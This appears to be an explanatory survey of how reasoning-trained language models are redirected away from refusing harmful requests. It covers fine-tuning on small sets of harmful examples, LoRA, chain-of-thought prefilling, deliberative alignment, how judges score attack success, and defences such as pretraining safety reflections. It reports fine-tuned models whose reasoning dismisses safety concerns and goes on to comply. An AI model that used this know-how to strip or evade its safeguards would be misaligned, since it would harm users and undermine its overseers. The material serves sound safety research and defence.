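# Redirecting reasoning-trained language models through fine-tuning and chain-of-thought manipulation

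## How reasoning models are built and how fine-tuning changes them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers build reasoning models mainly for mathematics, programming and other problems with many steps. Most of these models also receive safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Redirecting a model means undoing or bypassing its safety training so that it complies with such requests, either by training it further or by writing part of its reasoning for it. Researchers disagree about whether a model that reasons first resists redirection better than one that answers at once.

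A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting each from all the text before it. An ordinary chat model begins its answer with the first token after the user's message. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that such a model therefore has to commit to refusing or complying at that token, for example by starting with "Sorry" or "Sure". A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, usually between special markers, and then writes an answer that continues from it. The same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce both, with no second model checking the output.

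### Two routes to a reasoning model

One way to build a reasoning model is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network trained to imitate human preferences gives the score. Mathematics and code allow a simpler method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because the answers can be checked. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that a fixed function can compare the model's answer with a reference answer and return the reward directly.

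The best-documented early case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model that had learned only to continue text and rewarded it for two things in equal weight: a correct final answer, and reasoning placed between the right markers. Nothing in the reward graded what the reasoning contained. Over the training run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer, and the model began to recheck its steps and try alternatives, although nobody had given it worked solutions to copy at this stage. (The base model had met plenty of mathematical text before, as the paper concedes.)

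This first version, R1-Zero, wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the team added rounds of training on written examples and a final stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness score came from a network trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This score covered the whole output, including the chain of thought, while the helpfulness score covered only the final answer.

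The other way is distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger teacher's output, here including the teacher's chains of thought. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that these students went through no reinforcement learning themselves. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts a comparison in which a distilled student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

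Distillation takes little compute and works well, so many of the small open models that researchers attack are distilled students, which can have little safety training. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety-specific training for DeepSeek's students, although the teacher had received it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went through reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over written safety rules. DeepSeek's students and GPT-OSS-20B are both reasoning models, but a result on one may not hold for the other.

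### Refusal training, fine-tuning and access

Developers usually teach refusal after the main training, by training the model further on examples and preferences that favor declining harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Fine-tuning, which is any further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset or with a new reward, can strengthen or remove that mechanism.

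Supervised fine-tuning works from examples of the desired output. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write each example as a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and a target response *a*. Training then looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes the sum, over all examples, of

−log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ).

Training with this formula makes the target responses as probable as possible given the prompts. The formula is the same whatever the targets contain, so a model learns to refuse if they are refusals and to comply if they are harmful answers. For a reasoning model, the target can also include a chain of thought, so the examples may change the reasoning as well as the answer. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning needs no target text, only a grader that scores what the model writes.

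Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might represent the change to it as the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Microsoft uses LoRA in its hosted fine-tuning because it makes training faster and cheaper, and attackers like it for the same reason.

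Who can use these methods depends on who has access to the model and how much. When a model's weights are open, meaning anyone can download them, an attacker controls the training data, the reward, the training settings and the text the model continues from, without going through a provider.

A fine-tuning service gives the customer much less control. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads the examples and the provider chooses the algorithm and settings and runs the training. The provider can also inspect the data. Microsoft rejects training sets that fail its checks for harmful content, and tests the finished model with simulated conversations before releasing it to the customer. But in 2023 OpenAI's filter flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and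 colleagues uploaded. Another set of ten examples, which contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to obey, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%.

Some services have offered reinforcement learning too. In OpenAI's version, described in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies the grader, and the only supported model is o4-mini, an older reasoning model. According to the *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI is winding down its whole fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. An email reproduced on the company's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, gives existing customers until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs, a deadline that doesn't apply to fine-tuning open-weight models.

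In prefilling, someone writes the opening of the model's chain of thought or answer, and the model continues from it. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the effect lasts for one response. Anyone running an open model can do this because they assemble the model's input. Customers using a hosted model can do it only if the provider lets them write in the model's turn.

### How studies score safety

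Researchers measure whether redirection worked by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after. One such list, HarmBench, has 510 harmful behaviors, ranging from cybercrime to harassment, and 400 of them are text-only. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents another, StrongREJECT, which has 313 forbidden prompts with checkable answers. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

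Someone or something has to decide what counts as a harmful answer. People do it best but are slow and expensive, so most studies use an automated judge. The crudest kind searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. HarmBench uses a language model fine-tuned to recognize whether a response exhibits a given behavior. StrongREJECT has a language model fill in a rubric, which gives

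score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no usable content. That makes the score a mixture of willingness and ability, which matters for fine-tuned models: a low score after training can mean that refusals survived, or that the training damaged the model so badly that it no longer says anything useful.

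The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested prompts translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic on three open models. Keyword matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case where changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

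Some judges are much more accurate than others. Against human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, Souly and colleagues found that keyword matching overrated responses by 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.01 for both HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on the same 400 human-labeled responses, and even these two misclassified roughly one in ten. StrongREJECT's rubric agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%.

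Other test settings also affect the measured attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum response length can shift keyword-based rates by up to 30%. The number of attempts matters too, because an attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. A rate of 60% in one paper and 40% in another is therefore weak evidence about which model is safer. Differences within a study that uses one judge and one set of prompts are much stronger evidence.

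Reasoning models complicate safety scoring because a judge may or may not be shown the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave their judge only the prompt and the final response, so a model could write harmful details in its reasoning, refuse in its answer and still be scored as safe.

A model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so careful studies also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Fine-tuning can also cause over-refusal. In a test by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, training on data in which a tenth of the responses had been tampered with made three small models refuse 24% to 27% of ordinary instructions.

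### The baseline for models that do not reason

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that very little fine-tuning could remove refusals from the chat models of the time. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for under $0.20, and did the same to Llama-2-7b-Chat using its open weights. Llama's training took only five weight updates. Both models then complied with many kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training data. The May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues included a new test of small, newer chat models, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples, 250 (5%) of them harmful.

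| Study | Model | Training data | Harmful before | Harmful after | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | GPT-4, worst score of 5 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% | GPT-4, worst score of 5 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | GPT-4, worst score of 5 |
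| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, 5% harmful | 18% | 96% | Refusal keywords |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, 5% harmful | 0% | 94% | Refusal keywords |

The 2026 figures come from keyword matching on 100 requests, so some answers counted as harmful may have been useless. The direction of the change is still hard to doubt, because the change is large and the earlier result from a stricter judge supports it.

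A customer who tested the fine-tuned model only on its intended task would not notice the damage either. Huang and colleagues describe experiments that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using data with increasing shares of harmful examples. Harmful output rose with that share, but accuracy on the reviews hardly changed.

Evidence on fine-tuning with wholly harmless data is less consistent. In the 2023 study, one pass over Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. In the 2026 survey, LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples lowered the Llama model's rate from 18% to 5%. The models, training methods and judges all differed, so it is unclear which of these explains the opposite results.

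### Two expectations about reasoning

Reasoning models should arguably do better than this baseline. Earlier work reviewed by Yamaguchi and colleagues found that safety training in ordinary chat models mostly affects the first few tokens of the response, so fine-tuning only has to change how answers begin. A chain of thought gives the model hundreds more tokens in which to recognize a harmful request, and a model trained on safety rules may recall those rules there. Yamaguchi and colleagues also cite evidence that more computation at answering time can make models harder to trick with adversarial prompts. If deliberation catches harmful answers before the model gives them, fine-tuning should need more data or leave more refusals intact.

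The opposing argument is that a model's reasoning and the answer it checks come from the same weights, so fine-tuning that changes the answer can also change the reasoning. Verifiable rewards also train a model to find whatever chain of thought leads to a rewarded result, and that skill is not limited to harmless goals. If further training rewards compliance, the model may reason just as well toward complying, by planning the harmful answer or arguing for it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their safety statement, writing that a jailbroken R1 can produce more workable dangerous plans because it reasons well, and that further fine-tuning of a public model could remove its protections. If the argument is right, fine-tuning would remove a reasoning model's safeguards as easily as it did those of the 2023 chat models, and the model's harmful answers would be more useful to the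 person asking.

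## Training a model to reason over written safety rules

Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's method of training a reasoning model to recall written safety rules and reason over them before it answers. OpenAI described the method in December 2024 and had already used it on its o-series models, beginning with o1.

In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), Melody Guan and colleagues trace the failures of earlier safety training to two causes. Chat models had to respond immediately, without working through borderline cases, and they had never seen the safety rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model grades responses against written principles, any written rules are used only to produce training labels. The model being trained has to infer the rules from many labels, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries unclear.

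### How the training works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The procedure also requires prompts sorted into safety categories, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and a written specification of which outputs are safe in each category. Nobody has to write or label example responses by hand.

Suppose the training prompts include one of OpenAI's examples. A user sends a question in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded text. In the decoded text, the user asks for an untraceable payment method for a porn site, to avoid being found by the police.

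OpenAI first adds the specification for illicit behavior to the prompt, tells the model to consult it, and has the model respond. The model might decode the question, quote the rule against helping people break the law, and refuse. In their own version of this method, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*) instruct the model to cite the relevant parts of the policy, to choose between refusing, complying and giving a safe partial answer, and to treat the policies as its own memory rather than something the user sent.

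Another reasoning model with access to the specification then judges the result. If the cipher had led the first model to recommend a payment service, the judge would discard that example. OpenAI deletes the specification and the instruction from the prompts of the examples that pass. In this case, that leaves the coded question, a chain of thought that cites a rule, and a refusal.

Supervised fine-tuning on these examples comes next. Call the rules *r*, the user's request *u*, the chain of thought *c* and the answer *a*. The model wrote *c* and *a* with both *r* and *u* in view, but training minimizes the sum, over all examples, of

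−log p(*c*, *a* | *u*; θ + Δθ),

where *r* no longer appears. To make such chains of thought probable without the rules in the prompt, the model has to store the rules, or something close to them, in its weights.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model gets safety prompts without the rules, and a reward model that has the rules scores its responses. If the model answers the coded question several times, the refusals score well and the payment advice scores badly, so training favors whatever reasoning led to the refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which the reward models grade only the final answer.

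OpenAI published o1's reasoning on the coded question. The model decodes it letter by letter, notes that the user is trying to get around the policy, recalls the rule about facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses in one sentence.

Storing the rules in the weights avoids including a full set of policies in every prompt, which would make prompts long and slow to process. It also means further training can change what the model recalls or how much a recalled rule affects the answer.

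### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 compares it with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. On a set of harmful requests chosen to be difficult, o1 responded safely 92% of the time and GPT-4o 71.3%. On toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the figures were 98% and 94.5%. o1 also complied slightly more often with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (94% against 92.4%), so more refusing doesn't explain the gain. On requests that combined text with images, o1 was a little less safe than GPT-4o (96% against 99%), but it complied with 96% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

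OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. For the hardest of these tests it used StrongREJECT and goodness@0.1, which measures the model's safety against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each prompt. This is sensible because an attacker needs only one technique that works, and an average over all techniques would hide the few that do. OpenAI reported that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on this measure, and that it combined jailbreak resistance with low over-refusal better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced.

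These comparisons don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. o1 differed from GPT-4o in its reasoning training and general ability as well as its safety training, and any of these differences could have helped it recognize a jailbreak. The jailbreaks were also old. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed them against models without this training, so new attacks aimed at the chain of thought might work better.

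### Later models and a weakness in the rules

OpenAI used the method again on o3. Yuan and colleagues at the company later showed that o3 relied too much on a request's wording when deciding whether to answer. They gave it two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem, but it recalled the rule on weapons and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

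The researchers attribute this to training that taught the model when to refuse and said less about which outputs are dangerous. For GPT-5 they kept the structure of deliberative alignment but changed the target. The model may now answer in full, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives, and its reward in the last stage is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. To separate this change from everything else that differed between o3 and GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues also trained two otherwise matched models, one on refusals and one on the new target. The second was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

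OpenAI also trained the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They responded safely to 96% to 99% of known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, depending on the model and the type of harm, which is about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini. They did worse on harder conversations modeled on real use. For requests about nonviolent crime, the larger model was safe 69.2% of the time and the smaller one 65.6%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-4o. Users could also get them to break the developer's instructions more easily than o4-mini. When a user's message tried to make the model print a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-20b resisted 63.9% of the time and o4-mini 91.7%. Models with the same type of safety training can therefore differ considerably in how well they resist such prompts.

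### Teachers, students and old behavior

OpenAI didn't release its policies or training examples, so outside researchers have had to write their own. *STAR-1*, for example, used eight category policies and generated the reasoning with DeepSeek-R1. At OpenAI, a reasoning model could generate the examples for its own training, but outside the company a stronger reasoning model often writes the examples used to train a weaker one, which makes the first stage a form of distillation.

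Pathmanathan and Huang tested how well this works with seven teachers and six students. The teachers were six of DeepSeek's distilled models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The students were ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each teacher was given the relevant policy and wrote chains of thought and answers. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, filtered out the unsafe ones, and the students trained on the rest using LoRA.

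Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT for three students after supervised fine-tuning.

| Teacher | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 55.2% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 12.7% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 19.1% | 14.6% | 16.9% |
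| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 8.9% | 13.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 35.1% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 28.1% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 20.4% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 70B | 45.0% | 16.9% | 19.8% |

Most combinations made the student safer, some by a lot. But three of the seven teachers made Llama 3.2 1B less safe, and the largest teacher nearly doubled the attack success rate against it. Sharing a base model didn't guarantee a good match either, as Qwen 2.5 14B became safer with the 8B Llama teacher than with the Qwen teacher built on the same 14B base.

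Qwen 2.5 14B did much worse at mathematics when trained on a small teacher's reasoning. It solved 44.2% of the school problems in the GSM8K test after training on the 1.5B teacher's reasoning, compared with 87.1% after training on the 32B Qwen teacher's. Llama Guard both filtered the training data and judged the safety results, so its systematic errors could affect both.

The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. One prompt, framed as science fiction, was about how a scientist might make a virus deadlier. Before training, the student, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, answered it. After training, one of its responses cited safety policies and declined. In another, the model considered the harassment policy, which didn't apply, found that the request didn't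 violate it, and decided to comply.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each trained student with its original version. At every position in a text, both models assign a probability to each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where P comes from the trained student, Q from the original, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the trained student gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10%, while the original gives each 50%. The divergence at that position is then about 0.37, using natural logarithms. Pathmanathan and Huang averaged it over every position in the prompt and response.

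Unsafe responses had a lower average divergence than safe ones, meaning that the student's predictions stayed closer to those of the model before the training. The researchers conclude that the training adds new reasoning without fully replacing the old behavior.

The average is noisy because most tokens in a response have little to do with whether it is safe. The researchers got a clearer separation by comparing the two models' internal activations at the last token. They then had each student write eight responses and kept the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. Averaged over all the pairs, this cut attack success by 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, but reduced the students' accuracy on ordinary questions by 8% to 11%. Selecting by KL divergence cut attack success by 17% to 32% and reduced accuracy by 30% to 36%. Selecting by activations had almost no effect when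 chat models were compared with the pretrained models they came from, which suggests that the pattern is specific to training in reasoning.

The original students mostly complied with requests, which could also explain the KL result. Any compliant answer, harmful or harmless, may look more like their old behavior than a refusal does. The large loss of accuracy under KL selection fits this explanation, since choosing the least familiar response also discards good answers to harmless questions. The evidence links unsafe answers to the original model, but it doesn't show that leftover harmful tendencies caused them.

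Training without a teacher is one way to avoid a mismatch between teacher and student. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model on outputs it writes itself when given the policy, and reports lower attack success and less over-refusal than methods that fit the model to supervised demonstrations. On Fortress, a difficult jailbreak benchmark, the method reduced attack success by up to 45.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

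### Resisting prompts and resisting further training

OpenAI designed deliberative alignment to help a model resist adversarial prompts, and there is fairly good evidence that it does. Pathmanathan and Huang add a test using PAIR, an attack in which a second language model reads the target's response and rewrites the prompt, here for up to eight rounds. Training lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

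These results don't show whether the method also protects a model against further training, because in each case the attacker could change only the prompt and not the weights that held the rules.

Refusals that explain their reasons may survive further fine-tuning better than stock ones. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with the same four words. They found that a model learns a fixed refusal much as it learns to repeat any arbitrary sentence for every prompt, and they argue that this behavior is easy to overwrite. They instead trained models on responses that explain what is wrong with each request, then continued fine-tuning on harmless data.

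The explanations held up better than fixed refusals. After the further training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 58.7% of the time if it had learned from explanations and 74.8% if it had learned fixed refusals. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 70.1% and 86.5%. But the Mistral model trained on explanations had started at 10.5%, so it lost most of its safety even though the further training wasn't meant to remove it. These models wrote no separate chain of thought. Deliberative alignment uses similar request-specific responses, so it may share the advantage, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

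In the teacher-student experiments, some students went on to reinforcement learning meant to make them safer, with Llama Guard supplying the reward. For Llama 3.2 1B, the result depended on the teacher. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 28.1% to 14.0% with the 32B Qwen teacher, but rose from 8.9% to 28.1% with the 8B Llama teacher, erasing the whole gain from the first stage. These results come from a single small model.

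thezvi makes a more general argument about what the method can achieve. Deliberative alignment helps a model that already has acceptable aims to avoid mistakes in applying a set of rules. If the aims are wrong, careful reasoning only helps the model pursue them. Applied to fine-tuning, this implies that a retrained model could still know the rules and reason about them competently, yet reach the opposite conclusion.

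OpenAI doesn't claim that deliberative alignment prevents attackers from fine-tuning a model to bypass refusals. When it released gpt-oss, it warned that determined attackers could do this, and it reported that further reinforcement learning that rewards compliance "can be highly effective".

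## Supervised fine-tuning on examples of compliance

Training on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers removes most refusals from ordinary chat models. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at the University of Bristol published a test of the same attack on a reasoning model.

### A distilled R1 model before and after

In *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a few hundred harmful examples. They did the same to Mistral-7B, a model of similar size that doesn't write a chain of thought. Then they gave each model 100 harmful requests that weren't in the training data, on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment, disinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% on the reasoning model and from 8% to 78%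 on Mistral. The researchers first tried using a language model to judge the responses, but it missed many harmful answers, so they read all the responses themselves.

Before the attack, the student mostly behaved as the hopeful view of reasoning predicts. It usually recognized the harm in the first steps of its chain of thought, then worked out how to decline and what it could offer instead. In other cases it started working on the request and stopped later. Its only two harmful answers were about preparing chemicals, and both included safety warnings. However, its chain of thought did contain some harmful content. In one case the student speculated about how to make a toxic compound before refusing in its answer.

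After the attack, the chain of thought rarely mentioned safety. When it did, later steps overrode the concern, and in some cases the model gave itself a professional role, such as cybersecurity expert, before answering. The model also answered requests that the fine-tuned Mistral still refused. It did this by breaking them into parts and working through the background knowledge each part needed.

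Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability amplifies the damage from fine-tuning. Their results clearly show that a chain of thought didn't protect this model, but are much weaker evidence that it increased the damage.

The 18-point gap between the fine-tuned models is probably too large to come from the choice of prompts alone, since the sampling error with 100 prompts per model is about 9 points either way. But the comparison covers only one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, which come from different companies and had different training data and safety training. A fairer test would compare fine-tuned reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same base model.

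According to the paper, Mistral stayed at 78% mainly because it often misunderstood questions that needed specialist or historical knowledge and gave irrelevant answers. Its lower score therefore also doesn't mean that it kept more of its refusals. The researchers discarded outputs in which the reasoning model had misunderstood the question, but they don't say whether they did the same for Mistral. If they didn't, this would have widened the gap between the two models' scores.

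Other non-reasoning models have become as compliant as the distilled student. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five chat models, including a version of Mistral-7B, on 300 harmful examples. The Mistral model then complied with 93% to 97% of harmful coding requests, depending on the benchmark. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Bristol study's because the training and the judge differed, but models that answer at once can evidently exceed 78% compliance.

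The choice of reasoning model also limits how far the result generalizes. This distilled student was trained with neither reinforcement learning nor deliberative alignment, and a model trained with either could respond differently to the same attack. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, also tested R1 in 2025 and reported that fine-tuning could remove its safeguards.

Xu and colleagues' claim that reasoning makes harmful answers more useful is plausible, but they based it on reading the responses rather than scoring them for detail or accuracy. Their main results also include no mathematics or coding test after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much reasoning ability the model kept.

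### Safety reflection learned in pretraining

The distilled student had not learned to reason until late in its training. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a safety habit lasts longer if a model learns it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when the model learns to continue text.

Their method splits each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small safety classifier labels each segment "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The researchers insert the label after the segment, between the same kind of markers that enclose a chain of thought. After an "Unsafe" label, they add a token that ends the text, so that the model learns to stop there. Later instruction training uses the same format. The finished model therefore labels its own writing every few sentences. These labels are only a few words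 long and contain no argument, so they are much simpler than a reasoning model's chains of thought.

The researchers justify this method by arguing that removing harmful text from the training data isn't enough, because a model can infer harmful answers from harmless facts. They demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Explaining that a drug can cause heart failure is legitimate there, since patients ask about side effects, but naming a drug when someone asks for one that causes heart failure is harmful. The researchers trained a small model without any harmful statements, taught it to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. It still gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time.

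Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero but also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Adding reflections instead reduced the rate to 2.2% and left accuracy at 75%.

For the main experiment, Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary web text. They compared the reflecting model with one that had received standard safety training and with SafeLM, a public model of the same size. SafeLM's developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attack success was 7% on the reflecting model and above 75% on the other two. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, attack success on the reflecting model was 0%.

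These results depended on two measures that an attacker would have to accept. The researchers mixed only about 30 examples from each model's original instruction training into the attacker's data. For the reflecting model, they also changed the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, so that every answer began with the marker that opens a reflection. This made the model start with a safety check even if fine-tuning had taught it to answer without one.

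A company that sells fine-tuning could impose both measures, and the study assumes that it does. An attacker who has downloaded the weights has no reason to add safety examples to the training data or to make the model begin each answer with a safety check.

Without the two measures, attack success on the reflecting model rose from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning. These rates are about the same as those of the comparison models, which still had the added examples in their data. The researchers also tried reflections that included brief reasoning connecting one segment to the next, which is somewhat closer to a chain of thought. This helped against adversarial prompts, but the model still lost its safety when an attacker controlled the fine-tuning.

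Pretraining did make a difference while the provider's measures were in place. Another model learned the same reflections only during instruction training. It held up under harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit of reflecting. Deliberative alignment also teaches safety reasoning late, so it may be similarly easy to erase. This is a guess based on very small models that gave one-word verdicts, and a large model that can recall and apply a full set of rules may behave differently.

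### Harmfulness stays decodable

A model that has started to comply with harmful requests may no longer be able to tell them from harmless ones, or it may still represent the difference internally without acting on it. Tian and colleagues examined this in three of their fine-tuned chat models, which they tested on coding.

The researchers trained a probe at each layer of each model to separate 300 harmful coding requests from 300 harmless ones. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the late layers, AUC stayed above 0.97 after harmful fine-tuning, close to its level before, even though the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity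 requests.

The models changed their behavior without losing the information that a safe response would need. This doesn't mean their original safety mechanism survived. Tian and colleagues point out that they trained new probes for the fine-tuned models, and that a new probe can find information the model no longer uses. The harmful and harmless requests may also differ in subject and wording. A coding model has to represent that a request is about malware in order to write the malware, and a probe could partly rely on that.

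Tests of the models' behavior also suggest that fine-tuning separated recognizing harmful requests from refusing them. The researchers examined 32 harmful requests for which one fine-tuned coding model assigned at least a 90% probability to opening with a refusal. In 22 cases, the model began to refuse and then supplied harmful content anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends only on the first few tokens of an answer.

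Harmful fine-tuning also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the average refusal rate across all five models rose from 4.3% to 59%, yet they complied with 95% of the harmful coding requests. Their refusals no longer corresponded to whether a request was harmful. Average performance on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, fell only from 42% to 38%.

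The subject of the training data also doesn't reliably predict the damage. In one coding model, general harmful examples weakened refusals of malicious coding requests more than malicious code examples did. Tian and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't depend on inspecting the data. At every training step, the provider also trains the model to refuse eight fixed harmful prompts and penalizes changes in how the model begins its responses to them. The defense reduced average attack success from 95% to 23%. Like the reflecting model, it works only if the provider controls the training.

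None of these models writes a chain of thought, but the result fits what Xu and colleagues saw in their student model, whose reasoning sometimes still raised a safety concern and then dismissed it. They saw this only by reading transcripts and did not train probes.

### R1's censorship and its removal

Fine-tuning a model to answer what it used to refuse can also have a legitimate purpose. The best-known public example is R1 1776, a version of R1 that answers questions about topics the Chinese government censors. Perplexity, an AI search company, released it on February 18, 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776* page.

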